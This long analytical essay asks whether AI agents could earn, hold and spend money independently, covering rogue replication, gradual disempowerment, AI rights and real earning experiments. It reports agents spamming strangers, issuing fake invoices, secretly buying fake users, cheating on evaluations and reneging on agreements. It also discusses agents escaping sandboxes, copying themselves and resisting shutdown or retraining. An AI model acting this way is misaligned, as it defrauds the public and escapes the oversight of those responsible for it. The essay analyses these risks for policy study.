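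The paper argues from components that already exist, such as wallets, cloud services that software can order by itself, and agents that have earned some money online. It does not report an agent that has combined them and kept itself running. Qu and colleagues say there is still limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and that no comprehensive benchmark measures both an agent's earnings and its costs. One of their examples is an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing blog posts, which would cover a week of continuous operation at a dollar an hour and leave about $32. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the man who built the agent.

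They reply that an agent does not need to be good at business in general, because it could profit in one narrow field or only some of the time, and falling costs will give it more options. This is a fair answer to the claim that self-supporting agents are impossible. It is less convincing as support for the higher levels, where the agent must also pay for new copies and replace the ones that hosts shut down.

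Existing experiments are not very close to the goal either. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became well known, and a project called Spore.fun set up agents to reproduce and compete. But Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most such systems have a single source of income, usually selling joke cryptocurrencies known as memecoins. Some commercial products may not involve independent agents at all. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes research on more than 1,900 projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an AI agent was trading autonomously, although investors valued the projects' tokens at over $3 billion in total.

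### Agents that nobody can shut down

In the 2026 survey of AI and cryptocurrency from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic research group, Allen and colleagues use a stronger term, "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", for agents that cannot be shut down and that may also control wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody could release one on purpose, perhaps with malicious aims, or an agent doing ordinary work could escape its restricted environment and copy itself. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, had already warned with Marino about giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency.

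In the survey, Allen and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that have no operator. The company that runs an ordinary platform can suspend an agent that misbehaves and perhaps reverse a payment, but a blockchain has no such company. A bad reputation comes too late to prevent the harm, and it may never affect the person behind an anonymous agent. They suggest building limits into the infrastructure, such as spending caps and circuit breakers, but leave open how anyone could reliably find and stop an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls.

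Cryptocurrency also complicates the law. American financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an AI agent that pays other agents directly may rarely need to do that. Prosecutors have pursued people who run services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency, arguing that they are running a regulated business. Allen and colleagues consider it unclear whom prosecutors could pursue in this way if no human directs an agent's transactions.

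Yet the same survey rejects the idea that a wallet makes an agent independent. It says autonomy can mean either that an agent acts on its own perception and learning or that it can keep running when somebody tries to stop it. Modern agents have a good deal of the first kind but not necessarily any of the second, because an administrator can turn off the server. A wallet adds to neither kind. It lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, which ordinary payment systems can also do, as Stripe's arrangement with Cloudflare shows.

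Institutions also have more control over agents' money than the word "unstoppable" implies. Allen and colleagues find that new systems that let software make payments run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, because agents need a predictable unit of account. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main stablecoins, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. An agent could hold a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but its price would swing widely and suppliers might not accept it.

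### From single steps to the whole chain

Most of the separate steps are now possible for some AI system under some conditions, but an agent would have to complete them in sequence, over months, without a person to rescue it. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models completed many of the component tasks of replication but not the whole process on outside infrastructure. Identity checks gave the models particular trouble, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

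Small failure rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent must complete ten steps, from winning its first customer to starting its second copy, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time, so a modest improvement in reliability could make success routine. Qu and colleagues regard reliability over long periods as a central technical problem, since an agent often builds on its own earlier output and a small early mistake can spoil everything after it.

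An agent can retry some steps, such as going to another server company if one turns it down. But some mistakes are permanent, such as sending its savings to the wrong address or alerting an investigator who then looks for similar accounts.

Having many copies also improves the agents' odds of gaining access. If a thousand copies each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one almost certainly would. But copies of one model are not independent, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Allen and colleagues worry that even different AI models fail in similar ways, which could make an economy of agents fragile. Similarity between copies could help a gatekeeper, because whatever exposed one might expose the others, but it could also hurt if a method that gets one copy past a check works for all of them.

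### Why an AI system would try

An AI system able to do all this might have no reason to do it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive and asks readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He thinks the ability is alarming enough even without an explanation of the motive. That is a reasonable way to organise an argument, but it means that the essay gives no estimate of how likely any of this is.

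Qu and colleagues instead assume that agents follow instructions and pursue goals a developer has chosen, such as making money or staying in operation. The motive therefore comes from the developer, who might want the profits or might release an agent as an experiment, much as Bitcoin began. This makes the first step easier to believe, since people have already built partial versions. It also means that a person set up the first server, which gives investigators somewhere to start, although finding that person might not stop the agent.

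An agent with an innocent goal could still turn to crime. For example, an agent told to bring in revenue may find that spam or fraud earns more than honest work. Qu and colleagues expect alignment training to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

Allen and colleagues use instrumental convergence to explain why agents might escape without anyone intending it. This is the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek both. There is also some evidence of a more ordinary motive, which is to succeed at an assigned task. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR's 2026 study of whether AI systems could start unauthorised operations inside AI companies found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent trying to cheat might take extra compute.

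The motive of finishing a task would explain a sudden grab for resources better than it would explain running a business. An agent that takes compute to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep paying for compute once the task is over. Rogue replication needs a longer-lasting motive, either a standing instruction from a person or a goal that the agent keeps.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests selection as another possibility. Among many slightly different copies, those that earn more and avoid detection better would survive and multiply, while the rest would run out of money or lose their servers. This could happen even if none of the copies had survival as a goal at the start. But selection can begin only after some copies have lasted long enough to make others, so it cannot explain how the first ones got past the gatekeepers.

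## The view that gatekeepers will grant access willingly

On this view, people lose control through many decisions to give AI agents access to markets, each of which is sensible for whoever makes it. A shop sells more if customers' agents can buy from it, and a manufacturer may save money by letting an agent choose its suppliers. Because companies gain from granting access, this can happen without any AI system deceiving them or having a secret plan, and without anyone breaking a rule.

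At first all of this is delegated access, because a firm holds the accounts and is responsible for what its agent does. Over time, the firm's own people decide less. This view therefore most challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that access stays revocable, since a firm can come to depend on its agent and find it hard to withdraw that access.

### How competition rewards delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held for every society so far.

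A grocery wholesaler might use an agent to recommend what to order each morning. At first a buyer reads every recommendation. The agent is usually right, so the buyer starts approving small orders without looking. Then a rival drops the approval step and gets the cheapest strawberries before the wholesaler's buyer has approved an order, so the wholesaler drops the step too. A year later the agent is choosing suppliers and negotiating contracts, and the firm has stopped replacing buyers who retire.

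Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would make this happen across the economy. Firms that insist on close human oversight would make decisions more slowly, perhaps too slowly to compete. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems bring few comparable costs. Finally, a firm that expects AI to take over its purchasing has little reason to train young buyers now. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it matters a lot for gatekeeping because it removes the people who could take the work back.

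Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to push the other way, because errors cost money. Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose having a person check an order costs $5 and always catches a mistake, and a mistake costs the firm $1,000. Checking saves the firm money while the agent gets more than one order in 200 wrong, but loses money once the agent is more reliable than that. The firm would stop checking at the same point even if some mistakes cost other people far more than $1,000, unless the law made the firm pay for them.

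### Why institutions might stop serving people

Roughly 60% of American GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people can afford to buy things because they earn money by working. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

The early stages might look like a success. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

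Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived off taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar revenue and can give its citizens less attention. If the state taxed AI profits and shared them out to replace lost wages, citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

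Something similar could happen inside gatekeepers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people apply the law with some discretion, which helps tie institutions to human needs and values. If a bank automated its whole compliance department, it would still check its customers, perhaps more accurately. But no employee would be left to object when the bank's procedures conflicted with its customers' interests.

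Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly from the argument about competition. Absolute disempowerment also requires governments to let it happen, including governments whose citizens can still vote. The paper describes how that might happen but doesn't estimate how quickly.

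### Whether people would resist

People might refuse to go along with this. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without strikes, protest movements or serious political conflict. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can decline to walk through.

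He also argues that people respond to their beliefs about AI as well as to what it does. His example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause a revolt long before AI systems had much power. Jedlička calls such a revolt a "social singularity".

But beliefs can speed up delegation as easily as they can stop it. If every wholesaler expects the others to hand purchasing to AI agents, each has a reason to do it early, much as depositors have a reason to withdraw early in a bank run. Through this anticipatory disinvestment, the trade loses its trained buyers whether or not the agents turn out to be any good.

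Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. They also cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has argued that even when individuals are free to reject a technology, economic and military competition can still decide the overall result.

Governments have overruled competition before, as with the steamboat and meatpacking regulations that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and Jedlička is right that a forecast should allow for this. But workers and voters have the most leverage early on, when the harm is small and wages may even be rising. They have less once employers and governments need them less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomes the paper but knows of no good solution and finds all the known options "horrible".

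### When agents mostly deal with other agents

If the wholesaler's suppliers also use agents, their agents and the wholesaler's can haggle over the strawberries thousands of times a day. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, examines what happens when such trading becomes common. The paper uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and "permeability" for how far events in those markets affect the human economy and vice versa.

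A completely sealed sandbox would be useless because agents in it could not buy anything a person wanted. At the other extreme, agents take part in the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading towards something close to that by accident.

They also explain why one cautious gatekeeper cannot do much about it. A single bank can turn agents away, but how permeable the economy is depends on what other firms do. Changing it is a collective action problem, because each firm might prefer stricter limits for everyone but lose business by adopting them alone.

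Customers, too, may delegate to AI even if they dislike doing so. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A shopper who insists on haggling without an assistant, or who can afford only a weak one, may pay more.

Speed makes mistakes harder to undo. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and researchers have blamed automated trading programs that reacted to one another faster than people could step in. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy if the agents' trading isn't kept separate from it. Among other measures, they suggest a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

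They also propose digital credentials that regulators could revoke, and mention banning transactions with unregistered agents. Oversight would have three layers. AI systems would watch the market for fraud and other anomalies, and automated adjudicators could then temporarily freeze an account or a payment. Human experts would see only the most difficult or important cases.

This would probably catch a runaway agent sooner than a human team could. It would also hand most routine gatekeeping to AI systems, the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The proposal's tamper-proof records and human-readable audit trails would help people keep control if somebody regularly checked the cases that never reached the third layer.

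### The argument for giving AI systems rights

Some people accept that AI systems will become economic actors and conclude that the law should welcome them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Their aim is to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

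The argument concerns AI systems that can plan strategically, have at least moderate power in the world, and have different goals from people. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it. The system can predict this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

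Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. The numbers are only illustrative:

| What happens | AI systems get | Humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only the AI systems attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

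If the humans hold back, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI systems should therefore attack either way. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

One might try to fix this by giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. People would then exploit the AI systems instead of destroying them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI system would then get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. Obeying is now better for the AI system than fighting, which would give it 1,000, and the humans prefer exploitation to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone.

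But this solution can fail if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The humans must give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI systems, but they must also keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave the AI systems alone, and 3,999 is too little for both. The AI systems may also doubt that people will respect the right for long, because it only moves value from humans to AI systems, so people would gain by withdrawing it.

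People and AI systems both gain when they trade with each other. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, people provide computing power and an AI system provides a cure for a deadly cancer. Courts could not enforce a single promise not to destroy the other side, because the victim could not sue, but they can enforce billions of ordinary contracts. A war would end all future contracts, and both sides would lose the gains from them.

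Suppose trade adds an amount T to each side's total in the table when neither attacks. Peace then gives each side 3,000 + T, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack if T is more than 2,000. In this simple version, a side that expects to be attacked should still fight, because fighting yields 1,000 and holding back yields nothing. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but does not create that expectation.

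On this view, letting AI systems own property and make contracts would also make gatekeepers more powerful, because courts could take away a system's savings and contracts for fraud or violence. Fines might then deter AI systems as they deter companies.

### Whether AI systems would keep needing people

The argument fails if T becomes small, as it would if people had little left to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that a buyer can gain by buying a service from someone who is worse than the buyer at everything.

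Suppose an AI system can use an hour of processor time either to earn $1,000 designing drugs or to answer 20 customer complaints. Each complaint it answers then costs it $50 in lost income from drug design. A person who can answer five complaints an hour could charge the AI system up to $250 an hour, despite being four times slower.

This works only while processors are scarce. If the AI system could rent another processor for $2 an hour, it could answer a complaint for 10 cents, so the person could charge at most 50 cents an hour. The person would still have a comparative advantage, but T would be tiny and the person could not live on the wage.

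People might still control things that AI systems need, such as courts, chip factories and power stations. Salib and Goldstein's contracts depend on courts, so an AI system that destroyed human institutions would lose whatever the courts protected. *The Agent Economy* describes how engineers could remove this dependence. An agent that hires another would put the payment into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money when it receives proof that the work is finished. The paper also proposes that agents buy processor time and electricity directly from whoever registers to supply them.

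The proposal would reduce AI systems' dependence on banks and courts much more than their dependence on people. A smart contract can check a calculation but not whether a builder used decent concrete. The suppliers of processors and electricity would still mostly be people and companies, and people would still have to repair the power lines. So the assumption behind Salib and Goldstein's argument looks reasonable for the near future but weaker if robots do physical work.

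Salib and Goldstein consider whether AI systems would use their new rights to gain power, and think this is less likely than it seems because the incentives to cooperate are strong. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry, and their list of possible safeguards includes restrictions on AI systems owning assets. The two papers differ partly because Salib and Goldstein are trying to prevent a war, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence without one, possibly through many years of profitable trade.

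### Who could take access back, and at what cost

Someone who willingly grants access keeps control if they can cancel the permission, but they have to know it exists. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. Weeks earlier, the user had approved a general permission that covers checkout, so the shop sees a valid authorisation. The instruction not to buy never leaves the company that runs the agent.

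The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, addresses part of this. It covers agents with limited and revocable authority to act for a user, and would generally require them to record their actions as they happen. Luitel objects that it would not expressly require the agent's company, the shop and the payment service to keep linked records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can record the limits a user approved, but leaves open who pays when something goes wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also working on how agents prove their authority. Its draft plan of February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later.

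A clear right to cancel may become more expensive to use over time, even if the agent never resists and the contract never changes. The wholesaler would switch off its purchasing agent only if it expected the agent to do more damage than switching it off would. If it cancelled in the first month, its buyers would go back to reading recommendations. Two years later, it would have to hire and train new buyers, and some suppliers might deal only with other agents. It would also lose sales to rivals that kept their agents.

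A regulator could remove part of that cost by making every wholesaler stop at once, so that none lost sales to another, though foreign competitors might still benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more money a restriction costs firms and countries, the harder they will work to get around it. They regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps that need international agreement to last.

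A firm can test fairly easily whether it has kept control by switching its agent off for a week while it still employs people who know the work. If orders still go out, even late, the firm can in practice revoke the agent's access. Control is harder to measure across a whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, but as of 2026 there seem to be no public figures for either. Counting the firms that use agents is a poor substitute, because a firm whose agent drafts emails would count the same as one whose agent signs supply contracts.

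## Whether AI agents can earn money in open markets

Unlike a firm's purchasing agent, which spends money the firm has already earned, an independent AI agent would have to earn its own. In the few direct tests so far, AI agents made money when someone supplied the customers, but made nothing when they had a few days to find strangers willing to pay. The tests were small, and in each one the agent had help that an independent agent might lack, such as a bank account or a prepaid budget for running its model.

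### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs, a research group, gave seven leading models 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each model received unrestricted use of a Mac mini, a bank account holding $300, a Stripe account, an email address and a web browser, according to Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026), a news roundup from a training company. Because the experimenters arranged these accounts in advance, the agents did not have to persuade a bank or a payment processor to accept them.

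None of the seven earned anything from a customer. According to etailment, a German trade publication, they ran up $2,833.35 in API costs (the fees that developers charge when a program uses their models) and spent another $359.80 from their bank accounts. They also sent 2,797 unsolicited emails.

GPT 5.6 came closest to ordinary business. It spent $58 on advertising and attracted 48 visitors, one of whom started a $19 order but never paid. Muse 1.2 set up a CV-writing service, ran into spam filters, ordered 6,000 fake page views and then did nothing for more than 50 hours. Qwen 3.8 offered to check software code. When it could no longer send enough email, it invoiced 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not asked for. Grok 4.5 advertised a service called Applyboost to people whose addresses it had collected from an online forum, and sent similar invoices totaling $81.

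Press accounts differ on some of the figures. AI Daily Digest (2026) attributes $12,431 in invoices to Qwen alone, but in etailment's account, Qwen's and Grok's invoices add up to exactly that amount. The difference in the number of addresses Grok collected is harder to explain, since etailment reports 373 and the other two accounts report about 780.

The agents earned nothing, but that might have been different if Bottleneck Labs had not cancelled the invoices. Nobody knows how many of the 50 people billed would have paid. Qwen's invoices averaged $247 each, so two payments would have covered an average model's API bill for the whole run, which was about $405. Without experimenters watching, an agent might have found that billing strangers was the only part of its business that made money.

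Seven agents is also a small sample. If each had a one-in-ten chance of making a sale, all seven would still fail almost half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). With a one-in-three chance each, they would all fail about 6% of the time. So the result makes it unlikely that these models can reliably earn money from nothing in three days, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do. Occasional success would matter because somebody could run many agents and keep the ones that succeed. At $405 a run and a one-in-ten success rate, this would cost about $4,000 for each agent that made a sale, and one sale is much less than an income.

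Neither etailment nor Build Fast with AI mentions a comparison group of people. Seven people with $300 each, no contacts and three days would probably have sent fewer fake invoices than the agents did, but they might also have earned nothing.

### Who stopped them

Mail services acted first, limiting how much Qwen could send. When Qwen paid for a second service, that service temporarily suspended its account. Public complaints led Bottleneck Labs to end Grok's run. The experimenters also ended Qwen's run.

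The mail services reacted to the quantity and kind of email, as they would with a human spammer, so they did not need to know that the sender was an AI system. One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that gatekeepers often cannot tell what they are dealing with. This case weakens that objection, because a gatekeeper that watches for bad behaviour can stop an agent without identifying it, but the same method would miss an agent that behaved like a good customer.

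But the mail services stopped only the email, and Qwen and Grok both turned to invoices when they reached their sending limits. The sponsors ended those runs, since they could see everything the agents did and could switch them off. With an independent agent, the invoice recipients would have to complain to the payment processor, and the processor would have to act.

Bottleneck Labs concluded that none of the models was fit to run a business alone. In an earlier 24-hour test by the group, GPT 5.6 Sol lost about $100, earned nothing and secretly paid for test users to make its app look more popular. The group says it will run future experiments only in simulation. This is understandable, given what the agents did to strangers, but it means less evidence about real markets.

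### What an agent would have to earn

To support itself, an agent would need to earn roughly $135 a day, or $5.60 an hour, just to cover its share of the API bill ($2,833 divided by seven models and three days). The agents' purchases add about $17 a day. An agent that worked the whole time might cost more, because the average includes Muse's two idle days.

That is more than five times Qu and colleagues' figure of a dollar an hour. The blogging agent in their example made $200 in a week, which would have paid for a day and a half of running time at Bottleneck's prices.

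Running costs can fall, however. At $19 a sale, an agent has to make just over seven sales a day to pay for $135 of model use, but between one and two if the model costs a dollar an hour. Some models are already cheaper than others. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 costs $0.55 per test task and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.95, according to figures Build Fast with AI takes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If the same ratio held for running a business, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Muse Spark 1.3 would cut a $135 bill to about $78.

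But GPT 5.6 would have lost money even if it had cost nothing to run, because it paid $58 for advertising that produced one attempted order worth $19. Had the customer paid, it would still have been $39 down. One attempted order is far too little to estimate a conversion rate from, but it shows that there are two separate costs. Suppose an agent makes n sales a day at price p, spends a to find each customer, and costs c a day to run. It breaks even when

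n × (p − a) ≥ c

Cheaper models reduce c. They do nothing about a, and while a is larger than p, each extra sale makes the loss bigger.

A better model might reduce the cost of finding each customer by choosing a product that people want and describing it well. If that cost were $5, a $19 sale would leave $14, and the agent would need ten sales a day to cover Bottleneck's running costs. If running costs also fell by nine-tenths, one sale a day would be enough. Together, these improvements could make a hopeless business viable fairly quickly, so the September result may not hold for long. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, the same month.

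### A shop with customers supplied

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had no trouble finding customers. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

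Claudius still lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were almost all of its customers. It agreed to stop the discounts after someone pointed this out, but resumed them within days.

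Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check suppliers' prices in a browser. The business grew to four machines across San Francisco, New York and London, and by the end it rarely had a loss-making week.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that it shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying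 model. If so, having a copy of an independent agent check its work is less likely to make it reliable.

The improvement in under a year is evidence that agents' incompetence isn't permanent, but much weaker evidence that they can support themselves. Claudius had no access to a payment interface in the second phase, so a person checked its purchases. People also delivered the goods and rescued it from awkward deals. In one, it was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions months in advance, until a staff member mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. In another, it offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

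Its customers also knew what they were dealing with and trusted the company behind it, so they didn't have to wonder whether the shop was a scam. But some tried to cheat it for fun, which made the test harder than it would have been in an ordinary office. Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try as well.

Similar machines elsewhere share this limitation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. One was at xAI, according to *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Andon's founders. Andon Labs has since opened Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI system. Because the public can enter, the shop is a better test of whether an agent can attract customers, although some people visit only because it is famous for having an AI manager.

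Simulations suggest that some models can now trade very well when given a market. *E-Commerce Bench*, whose code is published by Alibaba's Qwen team, had 18 models each run an online business for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol turned a starting balance of 100,000 into 1,431,425. The same model lost about $100 in a day when Bottleneck Labs had it run a real app. The simulation covered a much longer period, but its designers also decided how buyers and suppliers would respond. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud, a weakness that real sellers would presumably exploit.

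### Freelance work

Freelance platforms might suit an agent better than a new shop, because clients go there looking for someone to hire. To support itself this way, an agent would first have to be able to do the work.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, measures how well AI agents can do paid freelance work. It consists of 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The models behind that score are now more than a year old, so it is better treated as a baseline than as an estimate of what agents can do in late 2026.

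An agent does not need a high score to make money, at least in principle. If an attempt costs $20 in model use and a finished project pays $200, the agent breaks even by satisfying one client in ten. But the other nine would be dissatisfied, and their ratings would soon make it hard for the agent to win more jobs. An agent that could predict which projects it would do well and refuse the rest would need far fewer attempts. The index gives every agent the same projects, so it does not test whether an agent can choose suitable projects or persuade clients to hire it.

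The only first-hand account of an agent trying to get onto these platforms is an email published in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The sender claimed to be an AI agent with a server, a budget for model use and 24 hours to turn $4.75 in cryptocurrency into $10. It said its instructions forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

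According to the email, the agent had not reached an identity check after twenty hours. Captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software, blocked it on several social networks. Other sites rejected its internet address or hid its posts, and one deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. The email lists Stripe, PayPal, Upwork and Fiverr as useless because they take too long to release money, apparently about two days.

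Schneier calls the emails "vaguely coherent", and nobody has verified the story. If it is accurate, cheap spam defences prevented much of what people usually expect identity checks to prevent. The payout delay is a weaker barrier. It stopped this agent only because of the 24-hour deadline, and an agent with a month could wait for its money. That agent would then presumably have to face the identity check.

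The target profit of $5.25 was also small. It would have paid for less than an hour of running an average Bottleneck agent, and the operator was paying for the model anyway.

### Why strangers might not buy

Build Fast with AI attributes the Bottleneck result to the agents' inability to get strangers to trust them, and says they could use their tools well enough. It argues that almost nobody answers unrequested offers of work emailed by strangers, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The article is a vendor's commentary, not a study, but the explanation fits what happened. The agents built websites, sent emails and issued invoices, and the missing step was always a customer's decision to pay.

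Buyers have good reason to hesitate, because they usually cannot judge a service until they have paid for it. They rely instead on ratings, recommendations or a name they know. People starting a business often get their first few customers from friends and former colleagues. A new agent has none of these, and greater intelligence does not give it a two-year record of satisfied clients. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that trust takes time to earn therefore seems to hold for small sellers as well as for hospitals and courts.

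Three days is too short to build a reputation, but an agent could build one over a year by doing small jobs cheaply and well, if it could pay its running costs in the meantime. It could also use somebody else's reputation, as remote workers with false identities already do.

Some buyers also need little trust in the seller because they can check the work before paying. A company that rewards people for reporting security flaws can test whether a reported flaw is real. A single $20,000 reward, which is within the range Rohlf gave, would cover about five months of model use at $135 a day. Qwen's code-checking service did related work, but it billed people who had not asked for a check. An agent skilled at finding flaws might support itself honestly on a handful of rewards a year, with no advertising and few customers. None of these tests measures how likely that is. The company paying the reward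 might also want to know who was receiving it.

### Agents that earn for their owners

An agent does not need to earn trust itself if it works for a person who is already trusted. Kubrio, a platform where children make films and games, runs on AI agents and has one employee, its founder Vlad Stan. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes one agent that checks the company's bank balances, subscriptions and failed payments each morning and sends him a report. He plans to let it pay contractors too, but he will approve each payment. Stripe's new service lets owners decide which accounts an agent can see, whether it can move money, and when a person must approve.

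Stripe reports that more than twice as many one-person businesses earned over $1 million in 2025 as in 2023, and that many solo founders rely on agents. Stripe has a reason to present these businesses favourably because it sells services to them, and its figures do not separate what the agents contributed from what the founders did. But the figures suggest that the most commercially successful agents will be those with delegated access, which earn money for a person who already has customers and a bank account.

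Claims that AI agents run businesses entirely on their own tend to be weaker than they first appear. In Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, the founder of Polsia, a platform where agents run businesses for its users, claims $500,000 a month. Nobody has published an audit of the figure. Polsia sells its users extra credits for agents' work and takes 20% of both what they spend on advertising and what they earn. It can therefore make money from people who hope that agents will run a profitable business, even if the agents never do.

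The founder also describes debugging payment problems and talking to investors himself. A misdirected support address once left 20 payment disputes unanswered, and Stripe almost flagged the account. Polsia's users take payments through a shared connection to Stripe, so losing that account could have stopped many agent-run businesses from taking payments at the same time.

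## Whether AI agents can hold and spend money: banks and cryptocurrency

An agent can pay for things through a person's bank account or from a cryptocurrency wallet. In October 2026 several large American financial firms barred outside agents from acting in their customers' accounts. No institution decides who may open a self-custody wallet, but companies still control most of what an agent could buy with one. Independent figures suggest that agents have bought very little this way so far.

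### The bank restrictions of October 2026

Muse, a personal AI agent made by Meta, reached the top of the app download charts in September 2026, according to The Paypers (2026). Agents of this kind can cancel subscriptions or pay by card for their owners, and some customers also gave them their banking passwords. National Law Review (2026) describes how four firms responded between 13 and 20 October:

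| Firm | Date | Rule for outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | May not log in or act for a customer | Let an agent read data such as balances through a connecting service such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Use Schwab's own AI assistant while it builds controlled, information-only connections for others |
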